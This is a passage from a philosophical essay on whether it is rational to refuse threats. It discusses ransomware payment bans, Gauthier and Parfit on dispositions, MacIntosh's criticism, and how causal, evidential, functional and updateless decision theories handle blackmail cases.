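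This is one reason why governments consider banning payments. A ban could also help organisations that have paid before, because attackers would have reason to think that the same hospital or school will behave differently next time. North Carolina bars its whole public sector, including schools and the state university, from paying. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, officials there said that the law discourages attackers from seeking money from public bodies. Experts who spoke to Government Technology doubted that such laws would reduce attacks, and StateScoop quoted one who thought that attackers might turn to victims who can still pay. Kidnappers in Argentina made a similar shift, from officials to executives. Jenkins adds that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect.

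On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) confirmed plans for a broader British ban, which would stop public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. It would cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet in force, and the government intends to enact it through its National Security Bill. Medium and large businesses could still pay but would have to report attacks.

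The plans are weaker than earlier versions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, explains that officials had wanted every victim to report attacks and had proposed that victims outside the ban tell the government before paying, so that it could block payments that would break sanctions. Under the new plans, medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but they need to disclose a payment only after making it.

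The ban will deter attackers only if they know whom it covers. They should easily recognize that a school or a hospital is covered, but the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators, for security reasons. Martin asked how criminals could be deterred if they don't know which victims are allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not reply. Schelling's warning about bargaining applies here, since a commitment that the other side cannot see gives up flexibility without gaining anything. An operator whose status is unclear could be attacked and then be unable to pay.

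Even where a reputation for refusing deters threats well, it gives a follower of CDT a reason to refuse only if someone will learn what he did and he could face more threats later. Kreps and Wilson's ordinary target defends his reputation through most of a long series of threats but still pays if one comes in the last round. The target of the Mechanical Blackmail faces no later threats, so he has no reputation to defend. Anyone who thinks he should refuse needs a reason that does not depend on future threats.

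## If it is rational to be someone who ignores threats, is it rational to ignore one?

Refusing to give in might be rational because of the disposition behind the refusal. On the standard theory of self-interest, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be the best act for him. David Gauthier instead held that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do best by having it, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

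In the Mechanical Blackmail, the refuser's disposition is the rational one to have. Suppose the threatener mistakes a refuser for a payer and sends him the letter. If such mistakes are rare enough that the refuser could expect to benefit from his disposition, Gauthier's theory implies that he is rational to refuse, even though he will lose $1,000,000.

### Gauthier's case for judging dispositions

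Gauthier cared mostly about promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, and the neighbour will help him if she expects him to help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once his crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping her, so he won't help if he always does what is best for him from that moment on. She can see this, so each harvests alone and both do worse than if they had worked together.

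The farmer would do better still if he seemed trustworthy and then cheated. According to Parfit, Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to rely on this, because they cannot always hide what they intend. Similarly, a target would do best to seem like someone who ignores threats while remaining ready to give in, but this works only on threateners who can be fooled.

Gauthier thinks the farmer is mistaken about what his reasons are. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and a way of deliberating that loses him his neighbour's help serves that aim badly. He should compare whole courses of action. Promising to help and then helping is better for him than making no promise. Making a sincere promise and then breaking it would be better still, but he can't plan to do that, because a promise he plans to break isn't sincere.

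Gauthier gives the same answer to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning that would make you miserably ill for a day. He is very good at reading intentions, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink it. Kavka thought drinking it would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention and collect the money. Gauthier thinks you should drink it. He argues that if it were the only way to convince the scholar, you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, waiting for a timer to release the toxin. Making up your mind to drink it gets you the same money without the bad night.

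If Gauthier is right, a target can become a refuser just by resolving to refuse. This would be an advantage over CDT, whose followers need a bet, a drug or a proud temperament to be refusers.

### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tested this way of thinking with a case he calls My Slavery, about two people on a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. Then one of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is much worse for him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man his slave by regularly threatening to explode it. He must leave his captive a life worth living, because otherwise the captive would have no reason to give in. Killing the bomber would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly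 dials a secret number.

The captive can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him. The bomber will see the change and stop threatening him, because he doesn't want to make a threat that he would have to carry out. Parfit also supposes that the captive can change only by convincing himself that it is always rational to ignore threats. This is worth doing, because the captive is almost certain to gain his freedom, and there is only a small risk that the bomber will threaten him again anyway.

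In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, the bomber forgets for a moment that his captive has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets the coconut the captive has just picked. The captive knows that the bomber always carries out his threats, but he ignores this one, and they both die. Parfit grants that the captive is not an irrational person, because he acted on a belief that it was rational for him to acquire. But Parfit considers the act irrational, since the captive knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

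The captive is in the position of a refuser who receives the Mechanical Blackmail letter by mistake. The bomber would not have made the threat if he had remembered who the captive was, but once he has made it, his disposition ensures that he will carry it out if the captive refuses, just as the blackmailer's unstoppable program would. The captive also has a record of giving in, which he did for as long as he was a slave. His change freed him because the bomber could see it.

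Gauthier at first accepted that the captive should ignore the threat, and wrote of Parfit's example, "We are unmoved." The story so far seems unlikely to change either side's mind, because Parfit's verdict will appeal to anyone who judges an act by its consequences, and Gauthier had rejected that test. Parfit therefore changed the story in *Bombs and Coconuts*, where he renamed the case Your Fatal Threat, to challenge Gauthier's own standard.

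### Three versions of the principle

Gauthier's theory says that it is rational to act on a disposition that is good for the agent, but a disposition can be good for him at one time and terrible at another. Parfit distinguishes three principles that Gauthier might hold. They give different advice about the coconut, and different advice again if we add that the disposition once saved the captive's life:

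| Principle | It is rational to act on a disposition if | Coconut threat | Coconut threat, after the disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | he acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| (B) | he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | Give in | Ignore it |
| (C) | he has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now | Give in | Give in |

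Gauthier at first held principle (A). Under (A), the captive should act like a threat-ignorer because he had good reason to expect that he would gain by becoming one, even though he can now see that he was wrong. Gauthier later decided that nobody has to stick to a disposition after learning that it has made his life go worse, and moved to (B). Under (B), the captive may hand over the coconut, since he is about to die because he became a threat-ignorer.

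Parfit then supposes that the captive would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Becoming one has therefore done him more good than harm, even if it kills him today, so (B) again implies that he should let himself be blown up. Parfit asks why he should remain a threat-ignorer and die merely because being one once saved his life.

The trouble with (B) is that it can imply different answers for two people who face the same choice with the same consequences. In the earlier example, a demand for $10,000 is backed by a threat of $50,000 in harm. Suppose two refusers each receive this threat by mistake and will never face another. One has escaped six such demands because of his reputation. As a payer, he would have paid seven times by the end of today and lost $70,000, so he is better off as a refuser even if he refuses today and loses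 $50,000. The other has escaped only two demands, and would have lost $30,000 as a payer. By (B), it is rational for the first man to refuse, while the second should pay, even though they differ only in benefits that neither of them can lose.

Gauthier might answer that giving in would return the captive to slavery, so he would lose little by dying. In Parfit's last version, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the captive will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Parfit argues that even Gauthier must now agree that the captive should try to lose his disposition. It is good for people to be able to lose dispositions that have become disastrous, so by Gauthier's own theory it is rational to act on that ability. If keeping the disposition would be irrational for the captive, it can hardly be rational for him to die by acting on it.

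This argument proves less than Parfit wanted. A man who stops ignoring threats whenever ignoring them would be disastrous gives in to disastrous threats, and a bomber who could read his character would know it. Parfit accepts elsewhere in the chapter that a disposition with an exception for disasters would have protected the captive less well. Being able to drop the disposition in a disaster amounts to the same exception. A narrower readiness to drop it when rescuers land would hardly have weakened the captive's protection beforehand, so the rescue party is a problem for (B). But the argument does not carry over to a refuser who is safe only because everyone knows he makes no exceptions.

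Principle (C) avoids all of these problems. Being a threat-ignorer stopped being good for the captive when the bomber made his threat, so (C) gives the captive no reason to ignore it. But if Gauthier adopts (C), he loses his defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps the farmer while he is asking for his neighbour's help, but not after she has given it. If he could break his promise quickly and secretly, it would be best for him to be untrustworthy for just long enough to do so, and under (C) breaking it would be rational. Similarly, a target who follows (C) will pay once the blackmailer's letter has come, so a blackmailer who can foresee this will send it.

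Gauthier might say that the captive's disposition is too strong for him to overcome. Parfit replies that this might excuse the captive but would not make his act rational. If nothing but a person's own desires and dispositions stops him from doing better, he could have done better in the sense that matters for judging what he did.

### The man who took the drug

In Parfit's other main example, which he calls Schelling's Case, a robbery victim takes a drug to make himself temporarily insane. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was clearly rational, but Parfit thinks the acts that follow are just as clearly irrational.

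Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work on the man. If so, they would be rational on anyone's theory. Parfit answers by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The robber then needs no convincing, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's theory it is still rational, because it comes from a disposition that is temporarily good for the man to have. Parfit points out that even Hume, who placed no limits on what a person might sensibly want, thought a rational agent must be trying to get what he wants.

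Gauthier also suggested that he and Parfit were using "rational" as a technical term, so it didn't matter if the result sounded odd. But he had said that the case shows that our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken, and he could not correct those ideas by giving the word a new meaning.

Schelling's Case defeats the claim that every act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition, but it does not defeat a narrower claim that would be enough to defend refusing. The robber leaves because he can see that the man will not open the safe, and he would have left even if the drug had no effect on how the man treated his manuscripts. A defender of Gauthier could concede that burning the manuscripts was irrational, and count an act from a useful disposition as rational only if the disposition is useful because other people expect that very act. Refusing to pay a blackmailer passes this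 test, since she leaves refusers alone because she expects them to refuse. But ignoring the threat over the coconut passes too, so anyone who thinks the captive should have handed the coconut over will also reject the narrower claim.

### From a useful belief to a true one

Gauthier's original argument for his theory started from the standard theory. He said that people who believed his theory would find it easier to become trustworthy, and that others would be more willing to cooperate with them. They would be better off believing it, so according to the standard theory it is rational for them to believe it. He concluded that his theory was the true one.

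Parfit reports a simple objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. Those implications therefore don't support Gauthier's theory in either case.

Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that we should accept his own. Parfit thought Gauthier was still confusing a useful belief with a true one. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of being rewarded for believing that Paris is in Ohio. Gauthier had agreed that a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality, so he could not treat the rewards of believing his own theory as evidence for it.

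*Assure and Threaten* gives a better reply by distinguishing acts from beliefs. The facts make a belief true or false however anyone arrived at it, but Gauthier denies that there is any similar standard for acts. He holds that an act is rational if good deliberation would select it, and that good deliberation is whatever way of deciding best serves the agent's aim. How well it serves that aim depends on the opportunities it opens up, such as the neighbour's help, as well as the acts it selects. Kagan's objection does not apply to this argument, because the argument does not rely on the standard theory of rational acts.

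Gauthier's argument doesn't refute the standard theory, and he admits that he has found no formal inconsistency in it. He objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and that we should prefer an account that avoids this if we can find one. Parfit had already answered that the standard theory does not fail in its own terms. Under that theory, people should acquire whatever dispositions are best for them, so someone who gives in to threats, and who could have become a person who ignores them but didn't bother, has not followed it. The theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

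### Intending and acting

Another of Gauthier's arguments came from his work on nuclear deterrence. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill more people and achieve nothing. Gauthier held in the 1980s that if it was rational to form the intention, it was rational to carry it out. Someone who accepts deterrent policies, he said, "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". The same reasoning sounds plausible for people who refuse threats, since it seems odd for a target to agree that he ought to be the kind of person who refuses and then call refusing a mistake.

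Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sees no inconsistency. It can be right to form the intention today and wrong to retaliate tomorrow, because these are two different acts and we can judge each on its merits. Unfortunately, doing the right thing today may cause someone to do the wrong thing tomorrow. Parfit adds that the policy needs only the intention or disposition to retaliate in order to work, and that any retaliation that results is an unwelcome side effect.

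Lewis and Parfit are right that, once a blackmailer has made her threat, someone who ignores threats can be glad of his reputation while regretting what it now leads him to do.

They still have to explain how a rational person could form the intention. Most people cannot sincerely resolve to do something if they are sure they will have no good reason to do it when the time comes. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) describes Gauthier's argument that retaliating must be rational, because it is rational to intend to retaliate and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. But that last premise supports the reverse argument just as well. Retaliating is irrational, so it cannot be rational to intend it. Which argument a person accepts will depend on what he already thought about retaliation.

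Lewis rejects the premise that both arguments share. He considers the suggestion that you can give yourself an intention only by giving yourself a desire that would lead you to carry it out, which would make carrying it out rational. He replies that if the new desire clashed with everything else you wanted, carrying out the intention would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy that one desire and work against all the others.

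Parfit accepts that it may be hard to become disposed to do what one thinks irrational, and that doing so might take drugs or hypnosis. But he doubts that Gauthier's theory offers an easier way. Someone who sees that retaliation would be pointless and suicidal would first have to persuade himself that it was rational, and he cannot come to believe this just because the belief would be useful.

### Gauthier changes his mind

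By 1994 Gauthier had decided that he had been wrong about deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* proposes that it is rational to honour a commitment only if honouring it will leave the agent better off than if he had never made any commitment. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, because he is ill for a day but has $1,000,000. The farmer also passes, because even after returning his neighbour's help he will be better off than if they had both worked alone.

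Threats normally fail the test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who together maintain the lane they share. The farmer who lives farther along decides to stop helping with the shared part, because he knows that the nearer farmer needs it and will maintain it alone if necessary. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the farther farmer still refuses to help, the nearer one can either carry out the threat and have no usable lane, or do all the work himself. He would rather do the work, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave him worse off than making no threat, so it would be irrational.

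Gauthier used to think that if it was rational to make the threat, given the odds at the time, it was rational to carry it out. He now objects that this ignores what the threatener has learned. The threatener made the threat because he believed it was his best option, and now that it has failed, he knows it wasn't.

The same test rules out some promises that are good bets. In Gauthier's example, a farmer scores 5 if he and his neighbour harvest separately. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of scoring 8 and a 20% chance of scoring 0, for an average of 6.4. His neighbour will help only if he promises to return the help whatever happens. But if he were unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him with 0, when he could have had 5 by promising nothing, so by this test keeping it would be irrational. He knows this beforehand, so he cannot sincerely make the promise and gets only 5.

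Gauthier says little about the people who receive threats, but we can work out what his test implies for them. A resolution to refuse is a commitment to do something costly in the hope of never having to do it, so it resembles a threat more than a promise. Suppose a target has resolved to refuse and the Mechanical Blackmail letter comes anyway. If he keeps his resolution, he will lose $1,000,000. If he had never made it, the blackmailer would have threatened him and he would have paid $1,000. Keeping it leaves him $999,000 worse off than making no commitment, so by this test he should pay. A rational target could see this in advance, so he could not sincerely resolve to refuse, and a blackmailer who understood his reasoning would send the letter. For a single threat, Gauthier's new theory recommends the same thing as CDT.

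Gauthier's view can give a different answer for a longer series of threats, because it allows the agent to evaluate a whole policy. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. It is then rational for the firm to retaliate on that occasion, even after taking into account any effect on its reputation. Gauthier says that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a "policy of threat resistance". By this test, the man who had escaped six demands of $10,000 can rationally refuse the seventh and suffer the $50,000 harm. Parfit's complaint about (B) also applies here, because the refusal is justified mostly by money that the man has already saved and will keep whatever he does.

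Gauthier also says that no rational policy can include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The disaster would outweigh everything he had ever gained from the policy, so he would not carry out the threat and could not sincerely make it. By the same reasoning, no target can rationally adopt a policy of refusing every threat, however great the harm. If being a refuser will save him $60,000 over his lifetime, he can stand up to a threat of $50,000 in harm but not to one of $500,000. The theory therefore supports refusing petty blackmailers but leaves the target exposed to anyone who can credibly threaten to ruin him. Under this theory, the captive in the coconut case should ignore the threat only if becoming a threat-ignorer has already done him more good than the rest of his life would.

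### MacIntosh's criticism

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories can support even promises, because the best disposition to have changes once other people have responded to it. It is best for the farmer to be someone who returns help until the neighbour has decided whether to help him, and then to be someone who doesn't. If he should act on whichever disposition is best to have, he should switch and break his promise, and the neighbour can predict this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Mark Vorobej had earlier made the same point about deterrence, where a retaliatory disposition stops being the best one once the attack has come.

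Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments would revert like this isn't deliberating in the most advantageous way, because everybody would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that no way of deliberating can avoid the problem if the agent's desires stay the same. If the target wants only money both before and after the letter comes, he should, judged by money, be a refuser before it comes and a payer after.

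This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the disposition must be the best one to have at the time of acting. Principle (A) avoids it by using the time when the agent acquired the disposition instead. But a defender of (A) then has to explain why that time matters more than the present. It isn't enough to say that the disposition was useful at that time, because Lewis and Parfit accept that it was.

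MacIntosh also thinks the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a country could prevent an attack by having its leader brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory recommends the brainwashing, because refusing it would make things go worse, but MacIntosh thinks it also forbids the brainwashing, because the result would be an intention to do something ruinous. This argument seems too quick, because a rule about which intentions a person can rationally form by deliberating need not forbid him to acquire one in some other way. Lewis's separation of the two acts would also remove the conflict. But Gauthier wanted a theory whose followers would never have to tamper with their own minds. If they need brainwashing to deter an attack, his theory loses much of its advantage over the standard one.

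MacIntosh argues that the agent's desires should change. If someone would get more of what he wants by wanting something else, he should come to want that instead. A target who cares only about money would come to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, and if a blackmail letter ever arrived, refusing would best satisfy his new desires. This target resembles Schwarz's proud Donald, except that MacIntosh believes a fully rational person's desires would change without outside help, much as his beliefs change when he sees new evidence.

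The new desire would also be selective. In the case of deterrence, MacIntosh says the agent should want to retaliate only against someone whom the intention to retaliate could have made less likely to attack. A target with the equivalent desire would refuse someone who threatened him only because they wrongly expected him to give in. If he learned that the person would have threatened him whatever he was like, he would not have this reason to refuse and could give in.

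People probably can't change what they want merely by seeing that wanting something else would be useful. Anyone who tries to prefer losing $1,000,000 to paying $1,000 faces a problem much like Kavka's, because he needs the preference only until the blackmailer has made her decision. Even someone who can change his preference has to do so before the letter arrives.

Gauthier's original theory, if it is right, justifies refusal by someone who was already a refuser when the blackmailer sent him the letter by mistake. A payer whom the blackmailer judged correctly has no disposition to refuse. Gauthier could say that he was irrational to remain a payer for so long. But Parfit points out in a note that someone who has irrationally kept the habit of doing whatever is best for himself may still act rationally when he follows it. To conclude that this payer should refuse, we would have to judge his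 choice by a policy he has never followed.

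## How do theories that evaluate policies arrive at refusal?

Gauthier argued that refusing is rational because being a refuser is valuable, and Lewis and Parfit rejected that inference. Functional decision theory (FDT) does not rely on it. Followers of FDT compare giving in with refusing directly, much as followers of causal decision theory (CDT) do, but they count more things as depending on the choice, including whether the threat is made at all. This comparison can favour refusing even if the target is not already a refuser.

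### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes his beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and outputs an act. Like addition, it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even though neither affects the other. A blackmailer who predicts her target's choice by working through his reasoning is like a second calculator. Although she makes her forecast first, it matches his choice because both come from the same function.

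Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's answers would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

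*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, applies this distinction to predictors. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT will take both boxes too, because the forecast does not depend on how he decides. For the same reason, a follower of FDT who owns an expensive car would pay a blackmailer who threatens all owners of such cars because most of them pay.

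To apply FDT to the Mechanical Blackmail, the target needs a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. One node stands for the output of his decision function when he has received the letter. One arrow runs from this node to the blackmailer's prediction, because she is predicting this output, and another runs to his act. Her prediction determines whether she starts the program, and so whether he has to respond to a letter. His loss depends on whether the program is running and on what he does.

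He first sets the output to "pay" and follows the arrows. The blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, the letter comes, and he loses $1,000. Then he sets the output to "refuse". He would lose $1,000,000 if the letter came, but the blackmailer predicts a refusal and never starts the program, so he loses nothing. He therefore refuses. A follower of CDT sets the node for his act instead. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the program is running whichever act he considers.

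| What the target supposes | Chance of a threat | Loss if the threat comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT: his procedure outputs "pay" | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT: his procedure outputs "refuse" | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| CDT: he pays | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT: he refuses | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both calculations use an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, written "do". It sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on that variable and leaves the rest alone. Let V be the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G his graph and x what he has observed. Each theory recommends the act a that makes an expected value, E, as large as possible:

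- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

A follower of CDT takes what he has observed as given and chooses the act that would cause the best result. A follower of FDT chooses the act that would have the best result if his decision procedure output it for these beliefs and observations. The expression FDT(P, G, x) stands for the result of his current deliberation. He can name that result before he knows what it is, so the definition is not viciously circular.

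The same calculation supports keeping promises. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Parfit's case of a man dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Under both CDT and EDT, he would keep his money once he was safe in the city, and the driver, foreseeing this, usually leaves him in the desert. Under FDT, he expects to lose $10,990 if his procedure outputs "pay" and $990,000 if it outputs "don't pay", so he pays. Under Gauthier's 1994 theory, he also pays the driver, but he would pay the one-off blackmailer too.

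### What the letter changes

A follower of CDT conditions on the letter, so he discards every possibility in which no letter came. If a follower of FDT did the same, he would pay, because the program would be running whether he set the output to "pay" or to "refuse". Instead, he uses the letter to choose which of his procedure's outputs to evaluate. Since a letter came, he evaluates what his procedure does on receiving one, rather than what it does when none has come.

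The blackmailer had to predict the victim's response to the letter before she decided whether to send it. His response therefore matters to her decision even if she never sends the letter, and he would overlook this if he assumed from the start that the letter had come. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes this into account as acting as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction, though the agent need not actually be in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a follower of FDT will sometimes refuse a blackmailer who has made a rare mistake, and will then lose the $1,000,000.

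A follower of FDT who has received the letter also has no wish to switch to CDT when deciding how to respond. He would evaluate the switch as he would any other choice, and anyone whose procedure is to switch to CDT whenever a letter comes will pay. He therefore doesn't need the bets or drugs that a follower of CDT might use to commit himself to refusing.

FDT's formula selects a single output for the observation the agent has actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy and then applies it to that observation. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. It doesn't matter in the Mechanical Blackmail problem, where there is only one kind of letter to answer.

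Suppose we change the case slightly so that the blackmailer can use a red or a blue envelope. She works out which colours the target would pay on and uses one of those, leaving him alone only if he would refuse both. If he assumes he would pay on red, he gains nothing by refusing on blue, because she would use red. The same is true with the colours reversed. If he evaluates his response to each colour separately, holding the other fixed, he may therefore find no reason to stop paying on either. But if he compares whole policies, he can see that refusing both colours costs nothing and that every other policy costs $1,000.

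### XOR Blackmail

FDT and EDT are different theories, although both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the termite letter case described earlier, which Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, EDT recommends paying the $1,000 and FDT recommends refusing.

In the Mechanical Blackmail, how the target would respond affects both the letter and the harm, but in XOR Blackmail it affects only the letter. Let p be the probability that the target's house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. If his procedure outputs "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and his expected loss is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. If it outputs "refuse", the letter comes only when the house has termites, and his expected loss is 1,000,000p dollars. Refusing is better by 1,000(1 − p) dollars. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the advantage at $1,000 because it counts the payment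 even when the house has termites, although a payer would then get no letter.

CDT also recommends refusing, but its followers describe the situation differently. Suppose the target has termites, refuses to pay, and wonders what would have happened if he had paid. A follower of CDT would say that the letter would still have come and he would have lost another $1,000. This implies that the predictor, who never errs, would have been wrong. A follower of FDT would say that the letter would not have come.

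In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) compare the three theories by separating the facts that an act A can influence from the background facts K that it cannot. A follower of EDT weights each possible background by Pr(K | A), its probability given that he performs the act. A follower of CDT uses Pr(K), its unconditional probability. A follower of FDT also uses Pr(K), but he counts a fact as background only if it does not depend on his decision procedure. Whether the blackmailer's program is running is therefore a background fact for CDT but not for FDT. Whether the house has termites is a background fact for both.

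*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has a version of the case with larger stakes, called Evidential Blackmail. A trading agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest and can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

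| Agent | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Gets the message, pays $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuser | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

After the message arrives, an agent that follows EDT compares only the two cases in which it would receive the message. In one, there is no scandal and the agent pays $100 million. In the other, the agent refuses to pay and loses $150 million from the scandal. EDT therefore recommends paying. Yet before any message arrived, EDT would have recommended spending up to $99.6 million to make such a payment impossible.

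Some defenders of EDT say that an agent that understands its own motives well enough learns nothing more from its act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defense does not help here, because the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

The best evidentialist reply is that an agent who refuses after getting the message will always find that there is a scandal, because the researcher is honest and never wrong. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they fairly state the thought behind this reply, which is that when you judge how well you would do by performing an act, you should consider only possibilities in which you perform it. Among agents who get the message, every payer ends up $50 million better off than every refuser. Isaacs and Levinstein also report a related defence by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who thinks that a theory would deserve Lewis's comparison to an ostrich if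 it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend this, and an agent who pays and concludes that there is no scandal is not deceiving itself, because the conclusion is true.

This reply is consistent, and it resembles Schwarz's defence of paying Stormy. Both take the demand as given and set aside the fact that refusers seldom receive one. But Donald's payment keeps his secret from coming out. The $100 million does nothing to prevent a scandal, so an evidentialist has to accept spending it on proof of something that was already true.

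### Bindings, algorithms and dispositions

An evidentialist who finds this loss too large can apply EDT to policies instead of acts. Before any message arrives, a policy of refusing is no evidence of a scandal, and it saves the agent $99.6 million on average.

One such theory is cohesive decision theory, from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, the theory tells you to follow the plan you would have wanted to commit to when your life began, before anyone had predicted your choices. Meacham was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory, holding that disasters people suffer because they cannot bind themselves do not count against a decision rule. Meacham suggests rejecting this claim. If Meacham is right, a causal theorist cannot excuse CDT's losses to blackmailers by pointing out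 that a target who could bind himself would have avoided them.

Cohesive decision theory implies that the target in Mechanical Blackmail should refuse, since before the blackmailer made her prediction he would have wanted to bind himself to refuse. He refuses because that was the best plan, and he does not have to suppose that his refusal affects whether the letter came.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also evaluates policies from the agent's standpoint before it observes anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the virus cases to show that this is only half of UDT. Applying CDT to policies is enough for the agent to refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail, but not in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher works from the agent's original code. UDT adds that the agent should treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, and suppose that every copy of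 the algorithm gives the same output. The researcher's prediction then changes along with the agent's policy, and the agent refuses. The version of FDT that selects whole policies has both features.

*Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Justin Fisher, stays closer to Gauthier. Fisher identifies problems in Gauthier's 1980s theory and offers a repaired version. He thinks intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either his version or CDT, and defends his by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. Schwarz groups it with FDT and Meacham's theory because under all three, people choose acts by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to perform them. By that test, the target should refuse the mechanical blackmailer, since refusers do better.

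These theories can have different implications when a prediction is very old. If someone forecast the target's behaviour before he was born, his disposition could not have caused the forecast, so the forecast would be irrelevant under a theory that counts only the causal benefits of a disposition. A follower of FDT would still take the forecast into account, provided the forecaster had somehow worked out what the target's decision procedure would do.

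| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail | Retro Blackmail, once the virus is active | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| CDT applied to policies | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT applied to policies | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| FDT and UDT | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

EDT applied to policies gives the same answers here as FDT because a policy of refusing is evidence of what the researcher will find in the original code, but not evidence of termites. The two would differ if refusing were correlated with a misfortune that did not depend on it. Suppose a gene makes people both stubborn and prone to heart disease. The target's policy of refusing might then be evidence that he is prone to heart disease, and under EDT this would count against the policy. Under FDT it would not, because his genes do not depend on the output of his decision procedure.

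### Supposing that a function had a different output

FDT's recommendation depends on a comparison with something that cannot happen. If the target's decision function outputs "refuse" when the letter comes, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To evaluate paying, he must suppose that the same function outputs "pay". Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. The formula for FDT avoids the difficulty by taking the graph as given, including the arrows that show what would change if the function had a different output. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for the arrows from the decision function. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

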